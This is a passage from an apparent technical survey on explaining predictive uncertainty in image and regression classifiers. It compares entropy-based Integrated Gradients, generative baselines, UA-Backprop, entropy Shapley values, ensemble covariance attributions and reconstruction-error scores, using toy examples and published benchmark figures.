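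Choosing the class doesn't fully determine the attribution either. The classifier is just as confident in A for (4, 2) as for (2, 0). With (4, 2) as the baseline, Q's attribution is (0.603, 0), because A's stroke is fainter in Q than in the baseline. With (3, 1), each pixel gets about 0.30. So one can attribute the classifier's uncertainty about Q to too much evidence for B, too little for A, or some of each. There is no unique answer to which pixels cause the uncertainty until someone specifies which confident image to compare Q with.

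With P as the baseline, the logit map for Q highlights the same pixel as the entropy map. So in this small example, the baseline matters more than using entropy as the output.

Real classifiers can have the same problem in a different form. Suppose a digit classifier gives all ten digits equal probability for a black image, so its entropy is 2.303. For an image that could be a 7 or an 8, the entropy might be 0.693. With a black baseline, the attribution scores for that image sum to the difference, −1.61, so the map mostly shows why the classifier is less uncertain about the image than about a black square.

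### A confident baseline and a realistic path

*Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) first applies ordinary Integrated Gradients to entropy. In one example, an uncertain prediction from a dog-versus-cat classifier, the map highlights a leash and a human hand. The method did poorly in the paper's measurements, although this map looks reasonable.

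They identify two problems besides the uncertain baseline. Black pixels still score zero against a black baseline. The images along a straight path are also unlike the training data, so the network's responses to them add noise to the map.

Their remedy uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on the same kind of images as the classifier. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Small changes to the code usually produce another realistic image. The method has four steps:

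1. Find a code whose decoded image is close to the original, but which the classifier assigns to the predicted class with almost no uncertainty. The decoded image is the baseline.
2. Find a second code whose decoded image reproduces the original as closely as possible.
3. Move in a straight line from the first code to the second, decoding along the way. The result is a sequence of realistic images that starts with a clear digit and ends with the doubtful one. A short straight path between images then corrects any error in the reproduction.
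4. Along this path, add up each pixel's contribution to the change in entropy.

The search in step 1 balances three requirements. If $\psi(c)$ is the image decoded from code $c$, which has $m$ numbers, the search minimises

$$d\big(\psi(c),x\big) + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j^2 - \lambda \ln p_{\hat y}\big(\psi(c)\big)$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original $x$, and the second keeps the code typical of the training data. The third, with a large $\lambda$, makes the classifier nearly certain of the class $\hat y$ it predicted for the original.

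If $\delta(\alpha)$ is the image at position $\alpha$ on the path, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$R_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial H(\delta(\alpha))}{\partial \delta_i(\alpha)}\,\frac{d\delta_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Ordinary Integrated Gradients is the special case in which every pixel changes at a constant rate. Because the baseline has almost no entropy, completeness now gives

$$\sum_i R_i = H(x) - H(x') \approx H(x)$$

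The map therefore accounts for nearly all of the image's entropy, and a black pixel can get a nonzero score if it is brighter in the baseline.

For the 8 that a network labelled "7", the baseline would be a clear 7. The map would probably highlight the strokes of the lower loop, since these make the image less like a 7. That would be useful to a viewer, but with a clear 8 as the baseline, the map might highlight gaps in the same loop. Perez and colleagues choose between such maps by keeping the baseline in the predicted class. However, an exact tie like Q has no single predicted class, and for a near tie, a tiny change in the network can switch the baseline from A to B.

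Their rule also selects the nearest confident image, but several images may tie for nearest. One distance they suggest is the average absolute change in the pixels, which makes (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 2) equally far from Q. The autoencoder would have to break the tie, so the explanation depends partly on which images are typical according to the autoencoder.

### How much entropy the highlighted pixels remove

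Perez and colleagues tested their maps by blurring the pixels with the highest scores and measuring how much the entropy fell. If $x^r$ is the image with $r$ pixels blurred, the uncertainty reduction curve at $i$ pixels is

$$\mathrm{URC}_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}} \max_{r\le i}\left[1-\frac{H(x^r)}{H(x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of test images. A value of 0.5 means that, on average, blurring could remove half the entropy.

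The curve records the largest fractional reduction in entropy so far. Suppose an image has an entropy of 0.8, which falls to 0.4 after 5 pixels are blurred and rises to 0.6 after 10. The curve reaches 0.5 after 5 pixels and stays there after 10, although the reduction is then only 0.25. It therefore shows whether a map identifies a set of pixels that lowers entropy when blurred, but not whether blurring more pixels raises it again.

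The points on the curve, such as 1% and 5%, are percentages of the image's information content, not of its pixels. Perez and colleagues approximate this content by the size of the compressed image file.

The results cover MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and three facial attributes from CelebA. The "black and white" method averages the maps from a black baseline and a white baseline. The "confident" method takes its baseline from the autoencoder but uses a straight path. The "generative" method uses the autoencoder for both the baseline and the path.

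| Method | MNIST, 1% | Fashion-MNIST, 1% | Smiles, 5% | Arched eyebrows, 5% | Bags under eyes, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Integrated Gradients | 0.469 | 0.109 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.117 |
| Black and white baselines | 0.379 | 0.083 | 0.149 | 0.209 | 0.146 |
| Confident baseline | 0.751 | 0.217 | 0.176 | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| Generative method | 0.747 | 0.201 | 0.318 | 0.243 | 0.173 |

On digits, a confident baseline raised the reduction from 0.469 to 0.751, and the realistic path did not raise it further. Clothing showed the same pattern. Perez and colleagues explain that in simple grey images the baseline is so close to the original that a straight path stays realistic.

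The path mattered more for faces. For smiles, plain Integrated Gradients removed only 0.076 of the entropy, compared with 0.176 for the confident baseline and 0.318 for the generative method. The gains were much smaller for eyebrows and eye bags, where averaging black and white baselines did almost as well as a confident baseline and needs no autoencoder.

Even the best method left most of the entropy in the face pictures. At the 10% point for smiles, the generative method removed 0.389 of the entropy. The remaining entropy may come from features spread over the whole face, or from missing evidence that blurring can't supply.

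A second test works in the opposite direction, starting with a blurred image and revealing pixels in the order in which they should lower the entropy. On MNIST, every method scored between 0.95 and 1, so the test hardly distinguished them. For smiles, the generative method scored 0.737 and plain Integrated Gradients scored 0.354.

The size of the autoencoder's code can also affect the results. For MNIST at the 1% point, the generative method's result was 0.474 with a code of four numbers, about the same as plain Integrated Gradients in the main test. With 32 numbers it was 0.743, and larger codes added little.

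### The effect of blur strength

These results depend on how strongly the test blurs the image. A strong blur makes the image unlike the training data, which can raise the entropy no matter which pixels it covers. Perez and colleagues found that a strong blur made every method look worse. For each task, they chose the weakest blur at which fully blurred images reach the network's maximum uncertainty, and they describe the reported figures as the best measured performance.

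Autoencoders of this kind also tend to produce slightly blurry images, so a baseline made by one may differ from the original in much the same places as a blurred copy does. This could give methods that use such a baseline an advantage in a blurring test.

Wang and colleagues used a similar test and got a very different ranking. They trained ensembles on four image datasets and measured only epistemic uncertainty, because blurring is likely to raise aleatoric uncertainty. They blurred only 2% or 5% of the pixels and reported medians, since blurring can push some images far from the training data.

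Both studies tested Blur IG, which uses a path from a blurred image to the original. In Perez and colleagues' tests, it removed almost none of the uncertainty, scoring 0.017 for MNIST at the 1% point. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it had the second-best average and removed 0.762 of the uncertainty for photographs of house numbers at the 2% limit. The studies used different networks, kinds of uncertainty and blur settings, and it isn't clear which of these changed the result. A ranking from one such test is therefore weak evidence of how the methods would rank on another classifier.

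The plain gradient also did better in these tests than its small size at the peak would suggest. Its average reduction was 0.541, compared with 0.607 for the best method. The tests use only the order of the pixels, so small gradients don't hurt its score as long as their relative sizes are informative.

UA-Backprop, Wang and colleagues' own method, performed best on average, and it needs neither a baseline nor an autoencoder. It passes each class's term in the entropy, $-p_k\ln p_k$, back to the logits, then divides each logit's share among the pixels that influence it. The scores are all positive and sum to the uncertainty. UA-Backprop takes a single backward pass, whereas Perez and colleagues' method searches for new codes for every image.

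But UA-Backprop can't distinguish conflict from missing evidence in the two-pixel example. With separate logits $z_A=2a$ and $z_B=2b$, each class contributes 0.347 to the entropy of Q, and UA-Backprop assigns 0.347 to each pixel. R has no strokes to assign the shares to, so UA-Backprop spreads them evenly, and each pixel again gets 0.347. The scores also can't be negative, so a map can't show that a pixel makes the classifier more certain.

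### Shapley values for entropy

Another way to avoid a single baseline image is to compare the image with many. Shapley values, which average a pixel's effect over every order of adding the pixels, can do this. If $v(S)$ is the result with the pixels in $S$ added, and there are $d$ pixels in all, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

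In an ordinary explanation, $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the pixels in $S$ keep their values and the others take values from reference images. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) replaced the prediction with entropy.

They justify the change with an example in which one feature sets the average of an outcome and another sets how widely it varies. Ordinary Shapley values give all the credit to the first feature and none to the second, even though the second determines how much to trust the prediction.

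There are two ways to define the entropy of a partly known image. The first measures how uncertain the label is given only the known pixels. The second averages the classifier's entropy over many ways of filling in the unknown pixels. Suppose a digit is equally likely to be a 7 or an 8 depending on one unknown pixel, and the classifier is certain of the label once that pixel is filled in. The entropy is then 1 bit by the first definition but zero by the second, because the classifier is certain about every completed image.

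The first definition is hard to compute because it requires the probability of each label for every possible set of known pixels, so Watson and colleagues use the second in their experiments. The totals also differ. Under the first definition, the scores sum to the image's entropy minus the entropy before any pixels are known. That difference is zero for Q if A and B are equally common, so the problem of the uncertain baseline returns. Under the second, the scores sum to the image's entropy minus the average entropy of the reference images.

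To apply the second definition to Q, let half the reference images be (2, 0) and half (0, 2), and let all unknown pixels come from the same reference image. With no pixels known, the average entropy is 0.090. If only $a=2$ is known, $b$ is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so the average entropy is 0.392. With both known, it is 0.693. Each pixel adds about 0.30 whether it becomes known first or second, so the scores for Q are (0.30, 0.30).

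This seems fairer than blaming a single stroke, but R also gets (0.30, 0.30). No method can distinguish the two inputs if it treats interchangeable pixels alike, satisfies completeness and uses a reference that favours neither class. Swapping the pixels leaves this classifier's entropy unchanged, so each pixel must get half the total, which is the same for both inputs. The reference has to favour a class, as a confident baseline does, for the maps to differ. A viewer could still compare the map with the image and see that the highlighted pixels are bright in Q and black in R.

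Watson and colleagues tried the method on networks that distinguish similar digits (1 from 7, 3 from 8, and 4 from 9). In their examples, the upper loop of a 9 and the downward hook of a 7 reduced epistemic uncertainty, while the odd angle of an 8 and its small lower loop increased it. These are plausible reasons for doubt, but the evidence is a few images judged by eye. The maps of aleatoric uncertainty were more mixed.

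They also ran a test with a known cause on four tabular datasets. When they added a little noise to one feature in the test data, that feature's scores became strongly positive or negative. This suggests that the method can find which input has changed, at least in a table with clearly separate columns.

Computing exact Shapley values requires considering every possible set of pixels, and even 40 features give over 500 billion sets for each score. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so Watson and colleagues used an approximation related to DeepLift. The scores also depend on the reference images and on how the method fills in missing pixels, a choice that Watson and colleagues leave to the user. Filling in pixels can produce unrealistic combinations.

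### Several predictions at once

Entropy is a single number for a classifier that gives each image one label. A network that makes several predictions at once can be unsure about each of them separately and also about how they go together. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, extended Watson and colleagues' approach to such networks with three kinds of attribution:

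- Marginal: the entropy of each prediction on its own.
- Sequential: the entropy that remains in each prediction once the earlier ones are known.
- Joint: the entropy of all the predictions together.

Suppose two predictions each have a 50% chance of being yes, so each has a marginal entropy of 1 bit. Their joint entropy is 2 bits if they are independent, but 1 bit if they always agree, because knowing one then reveals the other. A feature that changes the predictions from independent to always agreeing halves their joint entropy, but its marginal score is zero because neither marginal entropy changes.

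Koenen and colleagues proved that a feature's sequential scores add up to its joint score. Subtracting the joint score from the sum of the marginal scores gives the feature's effect on the dependence between predictions. In an artificial four-step forecast, a feature that controlled only the correlation between steps got a marginal score of zero, as expected, but had the largest negative effect in the sequential attribution.

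Koenen and colleagues experiment only with forecasts, such as bicycle rentals over a day, and not with images. For an ordinary classifier with one label per image, the three attributions are identical. They could differ for a network that labels several attributes of a face, but only if the network represents how the attributes depend on each other. If it treats them as independent given the image, the marginal scores contain all the information.

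### Networks with a separate output for uncertainty

Instead of computing uncertainty from the class probabilities, one can train a network to output it directly. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, do this for networks that predict a number. They add a second output for the variance, so the network predicts both a value $\mu$ and how far the true value $y$ is likely to be from it. Training minimises the sum over all examples of

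$$\ln\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The first term penalises a variance that is larger than necessary, and the second penalises a small variance when the error is large. For a group of similar inputs with an average squared error of 4, the best variance is 4. Once the network has learned to output this variance, any ordinary attribution method can explain it. The variance has no fixed maximum, so its gradient, unlike the entropy's, doesn't have to vanish for the most uncertain inputs.

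Iversen and colleagues tested the approach on artificial data with 75 features, five controlling the noise and 70 controlling the average. When they explained the 200 most uncertain cases with SHAP, Integrated Gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation, the five noise features ranked highest. Their adaptation of Watson and colleagues' method found about three of the five, and CLUE found about four. The comparison with Watson and colleagues' method isn't entirely fair, because that method used a different kind of model.

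The choice of attribution method still matters. Iversen and colleagues added five noise features to real wine data and used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to explain the same variance output. SHAP recovered an average of 85% of the noise features per prediction, while Integrated Gradients recovered only 61%.

For classifiers, they suggest explaining the entropy or predicting a variance for the logits, but they test only regression networks. The variance also represents only aleatoric uncertainty. The network learns it from the training data, so it won't necessarily be high for an unfamiliar object, such as a dress shown to a digit classifier.

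*Visualizing Uncertainty* describes a classifier whose outputs can distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence. It outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$, zero or more, for each of $K$ classes. The belief in a class and the vacuity, which measures the lack of evidence, are

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{\sum_j (e_j+1)}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{\sum_j (e_j+1)}$$

The beliefs and the vacuity sum to 1. A class's probability is its belief plus an equal share of the vacuity. If the two-pixel classifier gave $2a$ as evidence for A and $2b$ as evidence for B, the three inputs would have these values:

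| Input | Evidence for A and B | Probability of A | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, confident | 4 and 0 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Q, conflict | 4 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| R, blank | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Q and R still have the same probabilities and entropy, but their vacuity is very different. A second measure, dissonance, is high when the classifier assigns high and roughly equal belief to several classes, as it does for Q.

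These numbers are harder to turn into maps. To make the vacuity map, the method rescales each class's attribution map to run from 0 to 1, multiplies it by the belief in that class, adds the results and subtracts the sum from 1. This gives (0.6, 0.6) for Q and (1, 1) for R, so the maps differ. But it gives (0.33, 1) for P, where the second pixel has the highest possible vacuity even though the classifier didn't need it. In a photograph that the classifier is confident about, any background that supports no class would look equally uncertain.

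The dissonance map highlights pixels that support more than one class. In one example, a photograph of a cat, the classifier's beliefs are 0.35 in "cat" and 0.37 in "dog", and the map highlights the face and upper body, where cats and dogs share features. In Q, however, each pixel supports only one class, so the map is empty even though the input consists entirely of conflicting evidence.

The removal tests in *Visualizing Uncertainty* used up to 200 correctly classified images per class, chosen because the classifier had the highest belief in them, so they provide little evidence about how well the maps explain images the classifier is unsure about.

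## Attributing disagreement between models and distance from the training data

An ensemble's total entropy doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so explaining the epistemic part requires attributing a different quantity, such as the disagreement between the ensemble's members or the image's distance from the training data.

### The covariance of attribution maps

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, measure disagreement by the variance of the members' outputs. If the ensemble has $M$ members with outputs $y_1,\dots,y_M$ and an average output $\bar y$, the variance is

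$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(y_m-\bar y)^2$$

The output can be a predicted quantity, such as a price, or a classifier's score for one class.

Multiplying out the square turns the variance into a weighted sum of products of outputs:

$$s^2=\sum_{m,m'} b_{m,m'}\,y_m\,y_{m'}$$

The weight $b_{m,m'}$ is $1/M - 1/M^2$ when $m$ and $m'$ are the same member and $-1/M^2$ otherwise. For two members, the variance is $(y_1^2 + y_2^2 - 2y_1y_2)/4$. We can then attribute the variance by attributing each product and adding the results with the same weights.

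Suppose an ordinary attribution method divides each output completely among the features, so that $y_m = \sum_i R_i^m$. The product of two outputs is then

$$y_m\,y_{m'} = \sum_i\sum_j R_i^m R_j^{m'}$$

Each term on the right involves two features, so Bley and colleagues assign it to the pair rather than to either feature alone. When they add up the terms for all pairs of members, the score of features $i$ and $j$ becomes

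$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (R_i^m-\bar R_i)(R_j^m-\bar R_j)$$

This is the covariance of the two features' attribution scores across the ensemble, computed from an ordinary attribution map for each member.

If the scores in each map add up to that member's output, the entries of the matrix $C$ add up to $s^2$. This conservation property extends completeness to pairs. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the change in a member's output from the baseline, so if the members already disagree about the baseline, the matrix explains only the variance of those changes.

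### Two small ensembles

Suppose an ensemble consists of the models $a+b$ and $a-b$, and the input is $a=b=1$. The outputs are 2 and 0, so their average and variance are both 1.

The average of the two models is simply $a$, so an attribution of the average prediction gives $b$ no credit. But the members disagree only about $b$. Their maps are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the covariance matrix is

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

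Feature $b$ accounts for all of the variance, which is 1. A viewer who looked only at the map of the average prediction would conclude that $b$ didn't matter.

Now suppose the models are $a+b$ and $-a-b$. The outputs are 2 and −2, with an average of 0 and a variance of 4. The maps are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so every entry of the matrix is 1. Each feature contributes 1 to the variance by itself, and the two interaction entries add 1 each. The interactions arise because the attributions to $a$ and $b$ have the same sign within each model, which pushes the outputs further apart.

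Plain Integrated Gradients can handle both cases if its target is the variance. In the first ensemble, the variance equals $b^2$, and with a zero baseline $b$ gets a score of 1 and $a$ gets 0. In the second, the variance equals $(a+b)^2$, and each feature gets 2. Integrated Gradients only fails to split that total of 4 into single-feature and interaction terms. Attributing the average prediction is therefore the mistake to avoid, and using a covariance matrix is only one way to avoid it.

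### Reducing the matrix to a heatmap

The matrix for an MNIST image has 614,656 entries, far too many to show a viewer. Bley and colleagues reduce it to one score per pixel in two ways:

$$r_i^{\text{diag}} = C_{ii}, \qquad r_i^{\text{marg}} = \sum_j C_{ij}$$

The diagonal version keeps only the variance of each pixel's own score, so it leaves out interactions between pixels and can't be negative. The marginal version divides each interaction equally between its two pixels, so the total is still $s^2$. Its scores can be negative, and a negative score means that the pixel reduces the disagreement.

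The diagonal can hide information, as a third ensemble with the models $a-b$ and $b-a$ shows. At $a=b=1$ both outputs are 0, so the members agree, but their maps, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are opposites.

| Members | Outputs | Variance | Diagonal | Marginal | Integrated Gradients on the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ and $a-b$ | 2, 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| $a+b$ and $-a-b$ | 2, −2 | 4 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
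| $a-b$ and $b-a$ | 0, 0 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the last row, the diagonal version shows two sources of uncertainty even though the predictions agree. Mikriukov and colleagues found that maps become less stable as epistemic uncertainty rises. However, variation between maps accounts for disagreement between predictions only when the interactions are included.

The marginal scores match those of Integrated Gradients in every row. This always happens when the models are linear with no additive constants and the baseline is zero. The two sets of scores can differ in networks with several layers.

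Schiller and colleagues note that the derivation requires an attribution method that is linear in the output and conserves it, such as Integrated Gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation. The derivation fails for LIME and for Shapley values estimated from random samples. Random sampling can give two identical members different scores, and this noise would appear in the covariance as disagreement.

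For a classifier, the choice of output also matters. If one network gives classes 7 and 8 logits of 2 and 1, and another gives them 12 and 11, the probabilities are the same, but the variance of the logit for 7 is 25. Using the variance of the probability, or of the gap between the two logits, avoids this false disagreement. When the doubt is purely aleatoric, as with the conflicting input Q, there is no disagreement for the method to attribute.

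### A benchmark on regression data

Bley and colleagues compared their method with others on seven datasets, including house prices, wine ratings and electricity prices. All seven are regression datasets, where the models predict numbers, and none contains images. The ensembles had either ten separately trained networks or ten versions of one network, each with some units randomly switched off.

The test removed features in order of their scores, replaced them with values that were plausible given the remaining features, and tracked the variance. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better because it means the variance fell quickly. The table shows averages over the seven datasets, using the 100 most uncertain test examples from each. "Gradient × input" multiplies each derivative by the feature's value.

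| Attribution method | Separate networks | Units switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, covariance, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Relevance propagation, covariance, marginal | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| Relevance propagation on the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Gradient × input, covariance, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Gradient × input, covariance, marginal | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Gradient × input on the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
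| Sampled Shapley values on the variance | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated Gradients on the variance | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient magnitude on the variance | 0.482 | 0.510 |

The best method on average combined relevance propagation with the diagonal of the covariance matrix. Some of its lead over Integrated Gradients comes from relevance propagation, which did better than Integrated Gradients even without the covariance step.

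The results for gradient × input show where the covariance step helps. The marginal version scored about the same as gradient × input applied directly to the variance, and a short calculation explains why. Differentiating the variance gives

$$x_i\frac{\partial s^2}{\partial x_i} = \frac{2}{M}\sum_m (y_m-\bar y)\,x_i\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial x_i}$$

This is twice the covariance between the feature's score and the output. When each member's scores add up to its output, the marginal score is that same covariance, so the two methods rank the features identically. The improvement came from the diagonal version, which discards the interactions.

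That result is slightly awkward for a method designed to reveal interactions. Bley and colleagues suggest that an interaction is hard to assign to a single feature and depends on the other feature's value, so it becomes unreliable after the test removes several features. If so, the diagonal version may score better on the removal test even if it doesn't explain the original input better.

Interactions were useful in a separate example, where an ensemble was unsure about German electricity prices during a storm in February 2020. The matrix showed strong interactions around midnight between high renewable production and low demand. A heatmap of single features would have shown both quantities but not their interaction. The interactions led Bley and colleagues to suspect that the difference between demand and renewable production was driving the uncertainty. Over the whole month, uncertainty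 tended to be higher when that difference was small.

Like other results from tabular data, the ranking may not carry over to images. Schiller and colleagues have since tested the diagonal version on MNIST.

### Hats and eyeglasses

Bley and colleagues applied their method to photographs in an experiment where they knew what the training data lacked. They removed every picture with eyeglasses from the CelebA training data, then trained five networks to classify faces as male or female. Training the networks further on the omitted pictures raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2%. When they did the same with hats, accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.3%.

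For each feature, they selected the 100 test pictures that contained it and whose uncertainty had fallen most after the extra training. They compared the uncertainty maps from before and after that training, using relevance propagation with the diagonal version. They used the dataset's segmentation masks to add up the scores within the glasses or the hat, though drawing the maps did not require hand-checked outlines of the parts of each face.

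Before the extra training, the maps showed the omitted feature as a main source of uncertainty. Afterwards its contribution was much smaller. This is better evidence than a plausible-looking map, because the change in training is an independent reason to expect the map to change. The result also suggests that the maps could help identify what kind of training data to collect.

However, the
 choice of pictures made success more likely. The extra data had reduced the uncertainty for all 100, so the experiment doesn't show how often the map would attribute uncertainty to a hat when something else caused it. Bley and colleagues also didn't try other attribution methods on these pictures, and Integrated Gradients on the variance might have highlighted the hats too.

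### UA-Backprop step by step

UA-Backprop, by Wang, Joshi and colleagues, passes uncertainty back through the logits to the pixels. It starts from entropies instead of a variance and can explain total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between two entropies. Both are sums over classes, so each class $k$ has its own share:

$$U_k = -\bar p_k\ln\bar p_k + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_k^m\ln p_k^m$$

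If one network assigns probability 1 to the digit 4 and another assigns probability 1 to the digit 9 for the same image, these two classes each contribute 0.347 to the total disagreement of 0.693. The other eight digits contribute nothing.

UA-Backprop next divides each class's share among the logits of each network. The fraction of class $j$'s share that goes to logit $i$ is

$$c_{j\to i} = \frac{e^{d_{ji}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{d_{jk}/\tau}}, \qquad d_{jj}=1-p_j, \quad d_{ji}=-p_i \ \text{ for } i\neq j$$

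Here $d_{ji}$ is the derivative of the probability $p_j$ with respect to logit $i$, divided by $p_j$. The constant $\tau$ controls how concentrated the fractions are, and is 0.08 for MNIST. Wang and colleagues expect most of a class's share to go to its own logit. When a network assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the digits 4 and 9, about 98% of each digit's share goes to its own logit.

But when a network is certain, for example with $p_4=1$, every $d_{4i}$ is zero and the formula spreads the share of class 4 evenly over all ten logits. With the two networks that are certain of different digits, 40% of the uncertainty goes to the eight digits to which both networks assign zero probability. The final map could therefore include a good deal of irrelevant evidence even in the clearest possible case of epistemic uncertainty.

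The last step is to compute an attribution map for each logit. Wang and colleagues use FullGrad, which combines the size of gradient × input with similar terms for the additive constants inside the network. They rescale each map so that its scores sum to 1, multiply it by the logit's share, add the maps for all the logits, and average over the networks.

The rescaling makes any map satisfy completeness, even one made of random noise. Checking completeness therefore can't reveal a mistake here, although it can with Integrated Gradients.

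Removal tests give some independent evidence. In their blurring test, Wang and colleagues chose the blur strength that lowered each image's uncertainty most. At the 2% limit, the reduction on MNIST was 0.648 with UA-Backprop and 0.023 with random maps, so the choice of blur strength can't explain the result. Without the rescaling steps, UA-Backprop's reduction was 0.471.

On MNIST, FullGrad applied directly to the uncertainty did better than UA-Backprop, with a reduction of 0.691. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small colour photographs, UA-Backprop had the best result at the 2% limit, but the reduction was only 0.195. Either the maps missed most of the cause, or blurring a few pixels couldn't remove it.

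In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced a 10 by 10 patch of each image with the patch at the same position in a random training image. They kept the 200 images whose uncertainty rose most and placed a box of the same size where the average attribution score was highest. The table shows how often the overlap between the box and the patch exceeded half of their combined area.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
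|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 28.5% | 37.5% | 12.4% |
| FullGrad on the uncertainty | 28.5% | 29.5% | 11.4% |
| Blur IG | 12.5% | 29.0% | 7.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.0% | 10.5% | 5.2% |

A randomly placed box would succeed less than 5% of the time in images of 32 by 32 pixels. UA-Backprop was clearly better than chance, but on average it missed the patch in about three out of four images. Integrated Gradients was close to chance on house numbers, even though blurring its highest-scored 2% of pixels had removed slightly more of the uncertainty on that dataset than UA-Backprop did (0.649 versus 0.625). Wang and colleagues attribute its poor result with patches to scattered scores. Blurring the pixels that a map scores highest can evidently lower the uncertainty even when the map doesn't show a viewer where the problem is.

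### Dividing a distance among features

Ensembles require several networks, and all of them may agree about an image unlike anything in their training data. Distance from the training data avoids this problem. The Mahalanobis distance in TRUST-LAPSE, the monitoring system that gave the misread 8 a score of 0.44, even has the same pairwise structure as an ensemble's variance. If $\omega_{jk}$ is an entry of the inverse covariance matrix, the squared distance of a point $x$ from the centre $\mu$ is

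$$d^2=\sum_j\sum_k (x_j-\mu_j)(x_k-\mu_k)\,\omega_{jk}$$

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, proved that the Shapley value of feature $j$ is the sum of row $j$:

$$\phi_j=(x_j-\mu_j)\sum_k (x_k-\mu_k)\,\omega_{jk}$$

Missing features take their average values in this calculation. The result is exact and doesn't require going through every subset of features.

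Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The point (1, 1) has a squared distance of only 1.1, because the features usually rise together. The point (1, −1) has a squared distance of 10, above the usual outlier cutoff of 7.4, and each feature gets a score of 5. Each value is only one standard deviation from its average, so only the combination is unusual. A heatmap with two equally bright features wouldn't make that clear.

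Mayrhofer and Filzmoser therefore also give scores to pairs. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) extends the approach to measurements over time, so it can show which measurement was unusual and when.

For TRUST-LAPSE, the features in this formula are the numbers in an embedding, not pixels. The split could show that the 37th number made an 8 look unfamiliar, but a viewer would still need another attribution to find which strokes changed that number. One could also apply Integrated Gradients directly to the distance, though choosing a baseline would be difficult, as it usually is.

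### Reading doubt from reconstruction errors

Another method measures unfamiliarity in the pixels. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) add a decoder to a classifier. The first part of the classifier compresses an image into a short list of numbers, which the second part uses to predict the label. The decoder rebuilds the image from the same numbers, and the method uses the errors in the rebuilt image to measure uncertainty.

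A large reconstruction error indicates that the label is likely to be wrong if two assumptions hold. The classifier must do well on images that resemble its training data and badly on others, and the decoder must rebuild familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones.

The simplest version adds up the absolute errors of all the pixels. But an error in an irrelevant corner says little about the label, so Wang, Duell and colleagues weight each error by the pixel's importance to the prediction. They measure importance with Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many training images as baselines. If $\hat x_i$ is the rebuilt value of pixel $i$ and $\phi_i$ is its attribution score, the uncertainty is

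$$\sigma=\sum_i |x_i-\hat x_i|\,\omega_i, \qquad \omega_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|}$$

Each term of the sum is also one pixel's score in the explanation. Suppose three pixels have errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 and weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Their scores are 0.07, 0.05 and 0.08, which add up to an uncertainty of 0.20. The second pixel has the largest error but the lowest score, because the classifier hardly uses it.

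A reconstruction-based uncertainty score needs no separate attribution step, and the attributions always add up to the score. However, they explain only that score, not the classifier's entropy. For example, an ordinary-looking digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 might be easy to reconstruct but still leave the classifier unsure.

Wang, Duell and colleagues tested the method on retinal scans and blood cells, among other data. The score separated the retinal scans from similar scans in another collection with an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.739 for an ensemble. For blood cells from another collection, the AUROC was 0.997 for the score and 0.847 for the ensemble.

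The method also did well at detecting misclassified images, with an AUROC of 0.786 for retinal scans, against 0.757 for the ensemble. But the test sets mixed images from the original collection and the second one. If the classifier made more mistakes on the second collection, a score could do well just by separating the two collections.

There is less evidence for the maps. In one misclassified scan of a swollen retina, unweighted errors covered much of the image, while the weighted map highlighted the swelling. In a misclassified blood cell, the weighted map highlighted a nucleus with an indented shape. These regions make medical sense, but the importance weights alone could have highlighted them, so the maps don't show whether the swelling was unfamiliar or merely important.

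Wang, Duell and colleagues also prove that the prediction error always lies between two fixed multiples of the uncertainty. The proof assumes that the layers are invertible, meaning that they lose no information. Image classifiers normally discard a lot of information, so the guarantee doesn't apply to most of the networks one would want to explain.

### When an error appears in the wrong place

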